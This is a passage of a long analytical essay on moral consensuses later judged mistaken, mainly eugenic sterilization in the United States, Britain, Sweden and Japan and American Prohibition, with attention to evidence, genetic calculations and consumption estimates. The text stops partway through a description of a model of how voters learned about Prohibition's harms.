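# Rapid Moral Consensuses Later Judged Mistaken, and What Their Reversal Took

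## What a rapid moral consensus is and how its reversal is judged

A moral consensus is wide agreement, among an elite or the public, that a practice is right, required or intolerable. The agreement must be strong enough to change law or professional practice. Some consensuses formed quickly, changed laws and hospital routines, and later looked like errors even to people who had promoted them. One example is the compulsory sterilization of Americans whom officials classed as "feebleminded". Another is the national ban on alcohol, though historians still argue over how far it failed.

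Philosophers often use the word more strictly. Benjamin (1995), in *The Value of Consensus*, defined consensus as a collective unanimous opinion, with ethics committees chiefly in mind. Nations do not reach unanimity, so the looser sense is more useful for law and practice, but one of his distinctions is still relevant. In a complete consensus people share both a conclusion and the reasons for it, while in an overlapping consensus, a term he took from the political philosopher John Rawls, they share only the conclusion. His example is an American commission on research with human subjects. Its eleven members usually agreed even on detailed recommendations, but when asked for the principles behind them, the Catholics gave Catholic principles and the humanists gave humanist ones. An overlapping consensus may well survive the refutation of any single argument for it, because many of its supporters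 never relied on that argument.

An apparent consensus can also include people who go along with a rule without having judged it. Moreno, in *Consensus, Role and Authority of*, an encyclopedia entry on bioethics, observes that sociologists who write about consensus stress acquiescence to existing norms. As Benjamin notes, philosophers have long held that agreement alone does not make a position right. This also applies to the later agreement that an earlier one was a mistake.

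### Premise, value and means

A moral consensus usually combines a factual premise, a value, and a means. The factual premise is a claim about the world on which the moral judgment rests, such as "feeblemindedness is inherited". The value is what people think is worth protecting or owed to others. The means is the measure they choose to serve that value, such as an operation, a ban, or a longer sentence.

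Any of these can be wrong while the others are sound. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, lists ways a society might go badly wrong, several of which follow this division. A society could be right about whose interests count but mistaken about which treatment is healthy for them, or right about what is just but mistaken about how to respond to injustice. Williams does not think the location of the error changes the guilt, since he considers a persecutor who acts on a false factual belief not much better than one who acts on a false moral belief. The location does matter a good deal to anyone trying to find the error, because evidence can refute a premise or discredit a means but cannot by itself refute a value.

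The American campaign against alcohol can be criticized on all three points. Some of what it taught as fact was false. In *Did Prohibition Really Work?*, Blocker (2006) reports that by 1901 every state required temperance lessons in its schools, and that half of the school districts prescribed a textbook that portrayed liquor as always an addictive poison. Teachers tended to find the lessons unscientific.

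Other critics agreed that alcohol did harm but disputed the means of preventing it. *Prohibition* (1887), a medical journal's comment on the agitation of the day, treats drink as the chief source of crime and misery, then complains that reformers could not agree on a remedy. Some wanted total prohibition, others wanted restricted use, and others wanted high license fees that would close the cheaper bars. *The Prohibition Craze in Texas* (1904), from the Texas Medical Journal, calls the abuse of alcohol "a monstrous evil" but denies that any law could secure temperance. It proposes teaching children the effects of alcohol and waiting a generation.

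A consensus can also be mistaken in its values. *The Creation of the National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism* draws on a later commission of experts, which concluded that problem drinking fell substantially in the early years of the ban, yet many Americans felt the ban as an intolerable loss of personal freedom. On that account, the ban worked, at least for a time, but the public rejected it because it had undervalued liberty. The Texas critic had expected the ban to fail because he thought a law could neither secure temperance nor suddenly stop the sale and use of liquor. Evidence on how far drinking fell, and for how long, helps show which diagnosis is closer to the truth.

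### Where the clock starts

Adoption speed is the time from a stated starting point, such as the first law or the first operation, to wide acceptance. The choice of starting point can change this time from months to generations.

Congress proposed the Eighteenth Amendment, which banned the manufacture, sale and transport of intoxicating liquor, on 18 December 1917. The thirty-sixth of the forty-eight states approved it on 16 January 1919, according to the Constitution Annotated (2022), an official commentary on the US Constitution. Ratification took about 13 months, though Congress had allowed seven years. The change looked sudden from abroad. *The Effects of Indulgence in Alcohol* (1919), in a British journal, describes America's going dry as "a remarkable social revolution".

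Prohibition took much longer to adopt if we count from an earlier start. The Anti-Saloon League, the lobby that led the movement after 1905, began campaigning for an amendment in 1913, about six years before ratification. Six states had adopted prohibition between 1907 and 1909, and the 1887 medical journal already mentioned liquor laws in force in Maine and Kansas. Blocker counts a century of temperance movements leading up to the amendment. By the time Congress voted, supporters could point out that a majority of states had their own dry laws (Congressional Research Service, 2023). The 13 months of ratification therefore measure how long state legislatures took to approve nationally what most states had already adopted in some form.

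The speed was real. The movement had slowed by 1912, and in 1913 its supporters expected a long campaign, so the last stretch was faster than they had expected. Blocker gives the war a minor role in this, although wartime feeling is a popular explanation, because most of the state and congressional victories came before the United States entered the war and the crucial ratification votes came after it ended.

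The measured speed of a consensus also depends on the end point chosen. Prohibition took effect only on 17 January 1920, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Eighteenth Amendment and National Prohibition, Part 5*, so the time from proposal to operation was 25 months.

Data are left-censored when a process began before the records did, which makes its start hard to date. Denrell and Kovács (2015), in *The Effect of Selection Bias in Studies of Fads and Fashions*, tracked the popularity of words in the New York Times from 1985 to 2006. Many of the words had a history before 1985 that the data did not cover, so the researchers kept only words that did not appear in the first five years, which cut the list from 1,177,482 to 662,868. Historians of moral opinion seldom have that option, since no archive covers a period when, for example, the idea that drinking is a sin was absent.

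### The markers of reversal

Reversal is the abandonment of a consensus. It rarely happens all at once, so the events that make it up need separate dates. Experts may recant while practitioners carry on, and a practice may stop while the law behind it stays in force. Courts may overturn convictions one at a time, and governments may compensate victims decades later or never.

Eugenics, the attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children, shows how much the date of a reversal can depend on the evidence used. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, eugenics societies across the world changed their names and tempered their aims after the Second World War because the word had become so closely tied to Nazi Germany. Yet involuntary sterilizations of "feebleminded" women did not officially end in some American states until the 1970s. Dating the reversal by the name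 changes therefore puts it a generation earlier than dating it by the end of the sterilizations. The name changes are also weak evidence that opinions had changed, since many of the old beliefs and practices continued under other labels.

The repeal of a law can mislead in a different way. The Twenty-first Amendment ended Prohibition in 1933, according to the National Archives' *Joint Resolution Proposing the Eighteenth Amendment*. Blocker attributes the repeal primarily to the Great Depression, which had changed the economic setting, and finds that a substantial core of the public still wanted the ban back long afterwards. The repeal therefore does not show how many Americans had come to think the ban a moral mistake.

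*Medical Reversal* (Prasad and Cifu, 2011) uses a narrower definition, under which a medical reversal occurs when a new clinical trial, superior to earlier ones in its controls, design, size or endpoints, contradicts current practice. The reversal therefore occurs when the trial appears, whatever doctors do next. Under the broader definition, the trial is evidence of error, and practice has reversed only when doctors abandon the treatment.

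An appeal court may quash a criminal conviction because of a fault in procedure, without deciding whether the crime took place, so convictions can be overturned while police and prosecutors still hold the belief that produced them. Williams says that a society must compensate the people it has wronged "or at least stop continuing to victimize them". Compensation usually demands more of a government than ending a practice, which may take only an order, because officials have to identify the victims, accept some responsibility and find the money.

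### Six cases

Six cases, all wholly or largely American, supply most of the historical evidence. Under eugenic sterilization laws, state officials ordered operations on people whose supposed defects they believed were hereditary. Prohibition banned the alcohol trade nationwide to end the harm drinking did. In lobotomy, surgeons cut connections in the brain's frontal lobes to relieve severe mental illness. In the ritual abuse prosecutions of the 1980s and 1990s, prosecutors charged day-care workers and others with abusing children in organized rites, often based on suggestive interviews. Liberal opioid prescribing spread from the conviction that it was wrong to leave pain untreated and that patients in pain would rarely become addicted. The juvenile superpredator scare of the 1990s grew from a forecast of a coming wave of remorseless young offenders.

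All six cases were chosen because they ended in reversal, at least in part. We can therefore learn something from them about how a consensus is reversed, but not what share of fast consensuses fail, because the ones that lasted are missing. Denrell and Kovács found that the same omission distorts research on fads.

### The kinds of evidence

Official records, such as registers of operations, arrest counts, death certificates and court files, are the most straightforward source. Historians can use them to establish dates and quantities, but the records depend on what officials chose to write down and how they classified it. A register that lists a thousand "feebleminded" patients is good evidence that doctors made the diagnosis a thousand times, though poor evidence about the patients' minds. Records also become sparser when people hide a practice. Blocker notes that historians have better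 estimates of American drinking for the years after 1933 than for Prohibition because tax data became available again.

A run of records at regular intervals makes a time series, and researchers can ask whether the series bends when a law arrives. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, set out the standard model:

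Y_t = β0 + β1T + β2X_t + β3TX_t

Here Y_t is the outcome at time t, T is the time elapsed since the series began, and X_t is 0 before the law and 1 after it. The starting level is β0 and the existing trend is β1. The terms with β2 and β3 describe the break, whether a jump in level, a change of slope or both. Extending the old trend past the date of the law gives the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the law. The estimated effect is the gap between that line and the observed figures.

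Their worked example is Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. Using 59 months of hospital admissions for acute heart disease, they estimated that admissions fell 11 percent after the ban, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 7 to 14 percent. The method accounts well for slow changes, such as an ageing population, because they are part of the trend. But anything else that happens at about the same time as the ban can distort the estimate. For instance, Italian hospitals had been introducing a new blood test for heart damage since 2000, and changes in how doctors diagnose cases or officials record them can alter a count without any change in health.

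A comparison group helps, and past events sometimes create one. Craig, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions*, define a natural experiment as an event or process outside the researcher's control that divides a population into groups with different exposure. When Scotland set a minimum price for alcohol in 2018 and England did not, researchers could compare trends in alcohol-related deaths and hospital admissions in the two countries. A common method, difference in differences, subtracts the change in the unexposed group from the change in the exposed group over the same period. If deaths fell by 10 in the exposed group and by 4 in the unexposed group, the estimated effect is a fall of 6. This works only if deaths would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups, which nobody can observe directly.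 Some methodologists would reserve the term "natural experiment" for cases in which exposure was as good as random, but Craig and colleagues prefer the wider definition, partly because "as good as random" is hard to define.

Another way to check whether a measure caused an effect is to see whether the effect fades after the measure is withdrawn, as it should if the measure caused it. Prohibition seems well suited to this check because it was repealed, but repeal came in the middle of the Depression, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate.

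In a randomized controlled trial, researchers create the comparison by assigning treatment at random, so the groups differ only by luck in every other respect, including those nobody thought to measure. Trials have overturned practices that doctors were confident in. In one of the best-known reversals that Prasad and Cifu cite, a trial known as CAST contradicted the practice of giving heart attack survivors a class of drugs that steady the heartbeat. But nobody can ethically assign people at random to sterilization or prison, and a law that covers a whole country leaves no untreated group for comparison. Even a perfect trial of an alcohol ban could measure changes in drinking and illness but not whether the gain was worth the lost freedom.

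Laboratory experiments are more controlled than real cases but less realistic. A psychologist who stages an event in front of children knows what happened, and can then vary the questions to see which produce false reports. The results can show that a style of interview can create errors, but not that a particular child in court was mistaken. Ethics committees also will not allow experimenters to stage anything as frightening as the crimes in question.

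Content analysis measures attention by systematically counting or coding texts, such as newspaper stories about juvenile crime or citations of a medical paper. Denrell and Kovács, who relied on such counts themselves, warn that the press may stop covering an established practice because it is no longer news, even though people still use it as much as before.

Finally, formal models are equations or simulations in which a researcher specifies a rule of behaviour and works out what would follow. They are useful for ruling out easy explanations. In the newspaper archive, 87 percent of new words fell to less than a tenth of their peak frequency. When Denrell and Kovács simulated words whose frequency varied randomly around a constant average, only 19 percent fell that far. Chance of that simple kind therefore cannot account for the pattern, but the simulation does not identify what does. Similarly,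 a model in which people copy their neighbours can show that copying is enough to spread a false belief through a whole group, but a historian still has to find out whether anyone copied.

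## Eugenic sterilization: laws, operation counts and genetics

American states passed sterilization laws quickly but at first hardly used them. Indiana enacted the first in 1907, and by 1914 twelve states had one. Yet Lombardo's *Eugenic Sterilization Laws* estimates that by 1924 doctors had sterilized only about 3,000 people against their will, 2,500 of them in California. The other states therefore accounted for about 500 operations in 17 years. Some doctors had also operated before any law allowed it, but no reliable count of those operations exists.

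In 1914 Harry Laughlin, of the Eugenics Record Office, published a model sterilization statute for legislators to copy. It covered the "socially inadequate", meaning people who lived in institutions or at public expense. His list included the feebleminded, the insane, epileptics, the blind, the deaf, orphans, tramps and paupers. Orphanhood is not hereditary, and the list makes better sense as an inventory of people who cost the state money. Virginia passed a law based on Laughlin's statute in March 1924, partly to save money. The state's asylums had grown rapidly, and legislators wanted to relieve taxpayers. They also wanted to protect the doctors who performed the operations from malpractice suits.

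### Buck v. Bell

Before 1927, state and federal courts regularly struck down sterilization laws, either as cruel and unusual punishment or because they treated people unequally. Supporters wanted a Supreme Court ruling to override those decisions, according to Teaching American History's reprint of *Buck v. Bell*. For the test case, Virginia officials picked Carrie Buck, a seventeen-year-old in a state institution for epileptics and people classed as feebleminded. Her mother already lived there, and Carrie had a baby outside marriage. A sociologist from Laughlin's office and a Red Cross nurse examined the baby, Vivian, and judged her "not quite normal", which let the state claim a third generation of feeblemindedness. Laughlin sent a written deposition about Carrie without ever meeting her.

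The Court upheld the law by eight votes to one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reviewed Virginia's procedure, which included a petition, notice to the patient, a guardian, a hearing and appeals, and found it careful. He took the facts from the trial record. He reasoned that if a state can call on its best citizens to give their lives for the public welfare, it can ask a lesser sacrifice of those who "already sap the strength of the State". He cited as precedent a 1905 decision that upheld compulsory vaccination. Buck's side objected that the law applied only to people in institutions and not to the many outside them. Holmes replied that a law need only do as much as it can.

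The opinion combined a value judgment with a factual premise, and the premise was false. Lombardo recounts that Carrie had become pregnant because a relative of her foster parents raped her. Vivian later earned solid B grades in first grade and made the honor roll. Buck's own lawyer had conspired with the institution's lawyer to make sure the law survived. The hearings and appeals that impressed Holmes were unlikely to catch the error because nobody involved was trying to find it. Doctors sterilized Buck on 19 October 1927, according to Origins' *The Sterilization of Carrie Buck*.

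### How many operations

Historians disagree on how many people were sterilized under American eugenics laws. Lombardo gives a total of more than 60,000, under laws that 33 states had at some point. Teaching American History gives almost 70,000 in 31 states, about 20,000 of them in California. A 2015 review article, *Eugenics and Involuntary Sterilization*, gives about 60,000 by the Second World War. That is hard to reconcile with Lombardo's total unless very few people were sterilized afterwards, and North Carolina's program ran until 1977.

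Sterilizations rose steeply after the mid-1920s, whichever total is right. From 1907 to 1924, they averaged under 200 a year. If doctors performed the other 57,000 or so at an even pace until 1975, the slowest schedule these totals allow, they averaged about 1,100 a year. If they finished by 1945, they averaged about 2,700.

The Supreme Court's ruling may not explain the whole rise. It removed a legal risk, and more states passed laws after it. But the Depression began two years later and strained state budgets, and legislators had valued sterilization partly as a way to save money. Even with a complete yearly series, it would be hard to separate the ruling's effect from that of the pressure to cut costs.

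### Supporters and dissenters

Theodore Roosevelt, W. E. B. Du Bois, the birth control campaigner Margaret Sanger and the president of Stanford University all supported eugenics, as did women's clubs, charity organizations and various religious bodies. They generally saw it as a progressive reform that applied science to the public good. Supporting eugenics did not always mean supporting compulsory surgery, however, and Lombardo finds that sterilization won wide popular approval only in the late 1920s.

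Eugenic sterilization met opposition early. In 1913 a referendum to authorize sterilization failed in Oregon, and Nebraska's governor vetoed a eugenics bill, remarking that "Man is more than an animal". Catholics and their clergy largely opposed eugenics, as did many conservative Protestants. Pierce Butler, the only justice to dissent in Buck, was a Catholic, but he gave no reasons for his dissent. Religious critics like the Nebraska governor rejected the value behind the laws, so their objection did not depend on advances in genetics.

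Geneticists were divided over eugenics. *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* (Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues, 2026) describes how Reginald Punnett of Cambridge ended an influential textbook by calling for selective breeding and joined the British eugenics society in 1912. William Bateson, who gave genetics its name, sympathized with the society's aims but refused to join because he feared that a campaign would take over the young science. J. B. S. Haldane believed in a socially responsible eugenics, yet he wrote in the 1920s that science justified many of the American measures about as well as the gospels justified the Inquisition. In the United States, testimony from geneticists helped Virginia win Buck v. Bell.

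*Mental Deficiency*, a 1928 New Zealand newspaper article, reported a more technical objection from the geneticist T. H. Morgan, who thought it extravagant to claim a single Mendelian factor for feeblemindedness, meaning one gene inherited in the simple ratios Gregor Mendel had found in peas. Most geneticists of the time assumed that such a gene existed, and the best-known calculations for and against sterilization relied on the same assumption.

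### Punnett's calculation and Fisher's reply

Punnett was a committed eugenicist, but the figures he published in 1917 became the favorites of the movement's opponents. *Defective data* (Aylward and McGuire, 2025) traces their later history. Punnett treated feeblemindedness as recessive. On this assumption, a person shows the trait only if they inherit the faulty gene from both parents. Someone with one copy is a carrier, who appears normal but can pass the gene on.

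Let q be the faulty version's share of all copies of the gene in the population. If people mate at random, a fraction q² of them have the trait and a fraction 2q(1−q) are carriers. Now suppose that nobody with the trait has children. The next generation's parents are then the remaining 1−q² of the population, and the only faulty copies among them are the carriers' single ones, which make up half of the carriers' genes. The new gene frequency is therefore

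q(1−q) / (1−q²) = q / (1+q)

Put another way, 1/q goes up by exactly 1 each generation, so after n generations the frequency is q/(1+nq).

If 1 person in 100 has the trait, q is 0.1 and 1/q is 10. At 1 in 1,000, q is about 0.032 and 1/q is about 32, so the first tenfold reduction takes 22 generations. Punnett found that the next two tenfold reductions would take another 68 and 216 generations. Reaching 1 in 100,000 would therefore take 306 generations, or roughly the 8,000 years he gave.

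Progress is so slow because carriers are not sterilized. At the start, they outnumber people with the trait by 18 to 1 and hold 90 percent of the faulty genes. By the time the trait's rate has fallen to 1 in 10,000, they hold 99 percent.

The statistician Ronald Fisher replied in 1924, at the urging of the Eugenics Society, the main British lobby for such measures. He kept Punnett's assumptions but asked how far the share of people with the trait would fall in each generation, instead of how long each tenfold reduction would take. After one generation, q drops from 0.1 to 0.091 and that share drops from 1 percent to 0.83 percent, a fall of 17.4 percent. After three generations, the fall exceeds 40 percent.

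| Generations | Gene frequency | People with the trait per 100,000 | Fall since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 1,000 | none |
| 1 | 0.091 | 826 | 17.4% |
| 3 | 0.077 | 592 | 40.8% |
| 22 | 0.031 | 98 | 90.2% |
| 90 | 0.010 | 10 | 99.0% |
| 306 | 0.003 | 1 | 99.9% |

Punnett's and Fisher's calculations do not conflict. Punnett proved that a state cannot eliminate a recessive trait in any useful time by sterilizing the people who show it, but he did not prove that sterilization would have no effect. Fisher proved that most of the reduction comes early if the trait is recessive and as common as 1 in 100. For a trait that affects 1 person in 10,000, the same formula gives a fall of only 2 percent in the first generation. Fisher also argued that people with the trait tended to have children with one another, which would make sterilization work faster than Punnett had calculated.

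Punnett's and Fisher's calculations could not show that feeblemindedness was recessive, and asylum doctors had reason to doubt that the model fitted their patients. The psychiatrist Alfred Tredgold, who called Fisher's figure an "absurdity", estimated that only about 5 percent of people certified as mentally deficient had a certified parent. On Punnett's assumptions, 19 percent should have had at least one affected parent. Perhaps many affected parents had never been certified, or affected people had fewer children than others, or the trait was not a simple recessive. Whatever the explanation, sterilizing certified people could prevent only about one case in twenty per generation, and fewer if the operation was voluntary, as the British campaigners proposed.

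The Eugenics Society had been using the number mainly to persuade. Its president, Sir Bernard Mallet, asked Fisher for "something technical and rather difficult to understand" that would impress doctors, and in July 1930 Mallet counted the 17 percent figure among his main arguments. By the end of that year the society had dropped it from the new edition of its pamphlet. Its general secretary, C. P. Blacker, complained privately that Fisher now said he had meant the figure only as an academic calculation to correct the misuse of Punnett's calculation.

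### An uneven end

In *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942), the Supreme Court struck down a 1935 Oklahoma law that prescribed sterilization for repeat criminals. Jack Skinner had one conviction for stealing chickens and two for armed robbery. Justice William O. Douglas pointed out that a man who stole chickens three times could be sterilized while a man who embezzled three times could not, and he saw "not the slightest basis" for thinking that heredity followed that distinction. About 13 states had laws for sterilizing criminals at the time. Because the ruling rested on the unequal treatment of two kinds of thief, it left in place the laws for sterilizing people in institutions. The Court has never overruled *Buck v. Bell*, as Lombardo notes. Origins cites a report by two advocacy groups which found that 31 states and Washington, D.C. still allowed forced sterilization of disabled people in 2021.

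Nazi Germany's 1933 sterilization law borrowed from Laughlin's model, and Laughlin proudly published a translation. Lombardo puts the number sterilized at more than 350,000, while *Eugenics and Involuntary Sterilization* reports that German courts approved at least 400,000 operations in less than a decade. Both figures could be right, since some approved operations may never have been carried out.

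According to the review, the revelations about Germany caused a rapid decline in the American programs, but this cannot be true of every state. By the late 1930s supporters had begun to defend sterilization as a way to protect vulnerable women from unwanted pregnancy, a reason that did not depend on heredity. A program defended on those grounds could continue after the genetics had been discredited and the word "eugenics" had fallen into disgrace.

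In North Carolina, Black women made up 64.8 percent of the people the state's eugenics board had sterilized between 1964 and 1966, more than five times their share of the population. In 1973 Nial Ruth Cox, whom the state had sterilized, took the record of her operation to a law firm, and the resulting case exposed decades of abuse. By then feminists of color were campaigning nationally against forced sterilization. Fewer states have compensated survivors than have repealed their sterilization laws. According to Origins, only North Carolina, Virginia and California have authorized payments.

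### Britain, Sweden and Japan

Britain never passed a sterilization law, although it had many of the same experts and fears as countries that did, and the Eugenics Society tried hard to get one. The society's bill, which reached the House of Commons in July 1931, would have allowed only voluntary operations on people certified as mentally deficient, with the family's consent and official medical approval. The House rejected it by 167 votes to 89, and 130 of those against were Labour members. Some opponents doubted that the people concerned could knowingly consent. Britain did, however, confine people it classed as feebleminded, and a 1913 act that the society had lobbied for allowed it to hold them indefinitely.

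Sweden did legislate. topontiki.gr's *Υποβλήθηκε σε υποχρεωτική στείρωση λόγω νοητικής υστέρησης* (2018), a Greek news report, repeats the figure of about 60,000 people forced into sterilization between 1935 and 1976, which caused a scandal when the Swedish press published it in 1997. That roughly equals the lower American totals, though Sweden had a small fraction of the US population. The comparison holds only if officials in both countries meant the same thing by "forced", which a newspaper total cannot establish.

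Japan started later than Sweden or the United States. Its parliament passed the Eugenic Protection Law unanimously in 1948, according to the health ministry's chronology, *旧優生保護法に係るこれまでの経緯*. Legislators were worried about overpopulation and illegal abortion, and wanted to prevent the birth of "inferior" offspring. Parliament removed the eugenic provisions only in 1996. The official count is 24,993 operations, according to Hiroshima Prefecture's report, *旧優生保護法補償金等支給法への対応状況について*.

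Redress took another generation. In January 2018, a woman sterilized in 1972, at age 15, brought the first lawsuit against the state. The following year, parliament apologized and offered each victim 3.2 million yen, then about $29,000 (TRT World, *Japan passes a law to compensate victims of forced sterilisations*). On 3 July 2024, the Supreme Court held that the sterilization provisions had been unconstitutional and that the state owed damages. It rejected the government's argument that the claims came too late, calling that defence an abuse of rights and contrary to good faith (Supreme Court of Japan, *Case seeking state redress*, English summary).

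Parliament passed a new compensation law within months. Since January 2025 it has offered 15 million yen to each person sterilized, 5 million to a spouse, and smaller sums for some other claims, including 2 million yen for women who had abortions under the old law. The deadline for claims is January 2030.

Take-up has been slow. By the end of September 2026 the authorities had received 2,847 claims and approved 2,061, according to *旧優生保護法の補償審査、第20回部会で49件中23件を認定* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report based on government figures. Of the approved claims, 933 were for the full payment to people who had themselves been sterilized. That is fewer than 4 percent of the recorded operations, although many victims have died and their families can claim instead. Only 42 new claims arrived that September. Surgical records are often missing, so the review panel accepts testimony that is plausible given conditions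 at the time. To explain the slow take-up, Koji Niisato, a lawyer for the victims, said in Jiji Press' *Takaichi Meets with Forced Sterilization Victims* that some people may not have heard of the law and others may still be unable to speak out because of prejudice.

### Motive, consent and public support

At least 16,500 of the operations in the Japanese total were done without consent, TRT World reports. Officials recorded the other 8,500 or so as consented to, but the government no longer relies on that distinction. Its leaflet, こども家庭庁's *旧優生保護法について 国からの謝罪とお願い*, acknowledges that in quite a few cases doctors and officials are said to have deceived patients or told them nothing. American records pose a similar problem. Virginia's 1924 statute stated that many inmates would be a menace if discharged but could safely leave once they were unable to have children, so a patient who signed a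 form in order to go home had consented only on paper.

The counts also don't include the reasons for the operations. A superintendent might have wanted to prevent hereditary disease, free a bed, save the county money or spare a woman another pregnancy, and the operation would have been counted the same way. Some people sought the operation themselves. Aylward and McGuire found 47 enquiries about sterilization in the British Eugenics Society files they examined for 1930 to 1936. Only nine came from people who considered themselves disabled and wanted to avoid passing on a condition. Others wanted reliable birth control. One woman with mental illness in her family had lived apart from her husband for eight years to avoid pregnancy, and Blacker told her that her family history alone was not enough for the society to help.

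Operation counts are an even poorer guide to public opinion, because they record what institutions did. California's doctors performed five of every six operations in the country before 1924, but that doesn't mean Californians supported eugenics that much more than other Americans did. Similarly, operations could have surged after Buck v. Bell because superintendents no longer feared lawsuits, even if public opinion hadn't changed. In Oregon's 1913 referendum, which is a rarer and more direct kind of evidence, voters rejected sterilization.

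## Prohibition: figures on drinking, death and crime

Americans voted on alcohol in thousands of local elections, so historians know more about public opinion on Prohibition than on sterilization. They know much less about how much people drank during Prohibition, because the liquor-tax figures have a gap for those years and every estimate relies on indirect evidence.

The Eighteenth Amendment, ratified in January 1919, was in force for almost fourteen years. Congress passed the repeal amendment in 1933. National Prohibition ended on 5 December that year, when Utah became the thirty-sixth state to ratify the amendment (Levine and Reinarman, 1991, *From Prohibition to Regulation*).

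Meanwhile, the law had wiped out a large industry. Blocker counts 1,300 breweries making full-strength beer in 1916 and none ten years later. Economists are still studying the consequences. *Daughters as Safety Net?* (Aizer, Grafton and Pérez, 2025) uses Prohibition to examine how families respond when a parent loses work.

Drinking remained legal under federal law. The Volstead Act, which Congress passed in October 1919 to enforce the amendment, let people keep liquor at home for themselves and their guests. But it treated almost any drink above 0.5 percent alcohol as intoxicating, which stunned brewers who had expected ordinary beer to stay legal and probably surprised voters who had supported Prohibition as a way to discipline other people.

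### How much Americans drank

Illegal alcohol sales left no tax records, so Miron and Zwiebel (1991), in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, estimated how much people drank from death, mental health and crime statistics, such as cirrhosis deaths, mental hospital admissions for alcoholic psychosis, and arrests for drunkenness. This kind of estimate relies on years with good tax data. If cirrhosis deaths rose and fell with recorded drinking in those years, a researcher can work out how much drinking usually goes with a given death rate and apply that relation to the Prohibition years.

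Miron and Zwiebel estimate that drinking fell to about 30 percent of its earlier level at the start of Prohibition, climbed to 60 or 70 percent within several years, and hardly changed at repeal. The economist Clark Warburton had published very similar figures in 1932. Arnold and Sieg (2023) point out in *Policy Decentralization in the Post-Prohibition Era* that Miron and Zwiebel extended Warburton's analysis, so the two sets of figures are only partly independent.

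Each of these indirect measures can mislead. Cirrhosis usually takes years of heavy drinking to develop, so deaths lag behind changes in consumption, and diet and medical care affect them too. Deaths from alcohol poisoning can rise because the liquor is bad, even if people drink no more than before. The number of arrests depends on the police as well as on drinkers. If officers ignore half the drunks they used to arrest, arrests halve even though drinking stays the same. Using several measures helps because they are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction.

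Levine and Reinarman combined Warburton's estimates with tax-based figures for other years. The table gives gallons of pure alcohol per person aged 15 and over.

| Year | Spirits | Wine | Beer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| 1915 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 1925 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 1930 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 1935 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 1945 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
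| 1975 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 |

Nearly all of the fall was in beer, which is bulky, hard to hide and worth little per gallon. Warburton estimated that between 1911–14 and 1927–30 beer consumption dropped about 70 percent, while wine rose about 65 percent and spirits about 10 percent. This helps explain why people remember the 1920s as a decade of cocktails even though Americans were drinking less alcohol overall.

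*Legalise it* (Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka, 2021) reports an even larger drop in drinking, 63 percent between 1910 and 1934. The 1934 figure is based on legal sales in the first full year after repeal, so it leaves out whatever people still bought from bootleggers.

It is harder to say how much of the fall the national ban caused. Between 1917 and 1919 the federal government raised the tax on spirits from $1.10 a gallon to $6.40 and quadrupled the tax on beer. Wartime rules also restricted production. Warburton found that, after the first three years of Prohibition, Americans drank more than they had in 1917–19, when alcohol was still legal. The ban therefore looks like a considerable success compared with 1911–14, but only a brief one compared with the war years.

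Arrest records raise the same difficulty. In an early draft of *The Political Economy of Moral Conflict*, García-Jimeno (2011) tracked drunkenness arrests in 255 cities. Arrests fell from about 18 per 1,000 people to 7 before national Prohibition began, then started rising in 1920, the year it took effect. By the end of the decade they had returned to about 83 percent of their original level. He links the fall to the state bans of the 1910s. When he compared cities by how long they had been dry under any law, arrests were lowest in the second year.

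Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, accounted for other influences on drinking and reached a much weaker result than his earlier paper with Zwiebel. He concluded that Prohibition had a "modest and possibly even a positive effect" on consumption. He suggested three explanations: drinkers may have cared little about price, the ban may have made alcohol more attractive, or prices may not have risen much because bootleggers could evade the law cheaply. He found some support for the last explanation in the data. But Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka (2020), in *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition*, cited estimates that prices rose at least fivefold.

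Miron's two results can both be true if much of the fall would have happened without the national law. People drank less in the 1920s than in 1910, but the evidence that the Eighteenth Amendment was the main reason is much weaker than the evidence for the drop itself.

### Deaths and poisoned liquor

Death rates from cirrhosis and alcoholism fell steeply in the late 1910s and in the first years of the ban. They rose after that, but Blocker notes that they generally stayed below the peaks of 1900–1915. Because the decline began before 1920, the death rates don't show how much of it the national law caused.

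The ban also made drinking more dangerous. Bootleggers redistilled industrial alcohol, and in the mid-1920s federal authorities responded by requiring manufacturers to add high levels of methanol, a poison that redistillation hardly removes. Over three days in October 1928, methanol poisoning killed 25 people in New York City. National estimates range from 1,600 to 11,700 deaths a year, so the true number is very uncertain.

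Jacks and his colleagues looked for these deaths by studying what happened when legal liquor returned. The repeal amendment let states decide whether to allow sales, and many passed the choice to counties and cities, so places legalized liquor at different times. By 1935, 40 states allowed at least some sales and 8 did not. The researchers used the differences in timing as a natural experiment, comparing changes in death rates from 1933 to 1936 in 946 cities with fewer than 400,000 people.

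In cities that legalized alcohol sales, deaths from accidents other than car crashes fell by 11.6 percent, or about 3,277 fewer urban deaths a year by the researchers' estimate. They attribute the fall to safer liquor, which is plausible but unproven because the records do not separate poisonings from other accidents in the category, such as lightning strikes and attacks by venomous animals.

The same study found no discernible change in homicide when cities legalized alcohol sales. The team's 2021 summary had reported a 14.7 percent fall, but it disappeared when they revised the analysis. The lack of change needs explaining because most people who think Prohibition failed think of gangsters.

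### García-Jimeno's model of learning from crime

The published version of *The Political Economy of Moral Conflict* (García-Jimeno, 2016) attributes a 15 percent increase in the homicide rate to the enforcement of Prohibition. The estimate comes from a model of how voters learned about the ban's harms. The 2011 draft describes the model in detail.

In the model, each resident of a city has a moral view, which is how much they mind other people's drinking. This view never changes, and parents pass it on to their children. Residents also have a belief about how enforcing the ban will affect violence, but they are unsure of it and can revise it.

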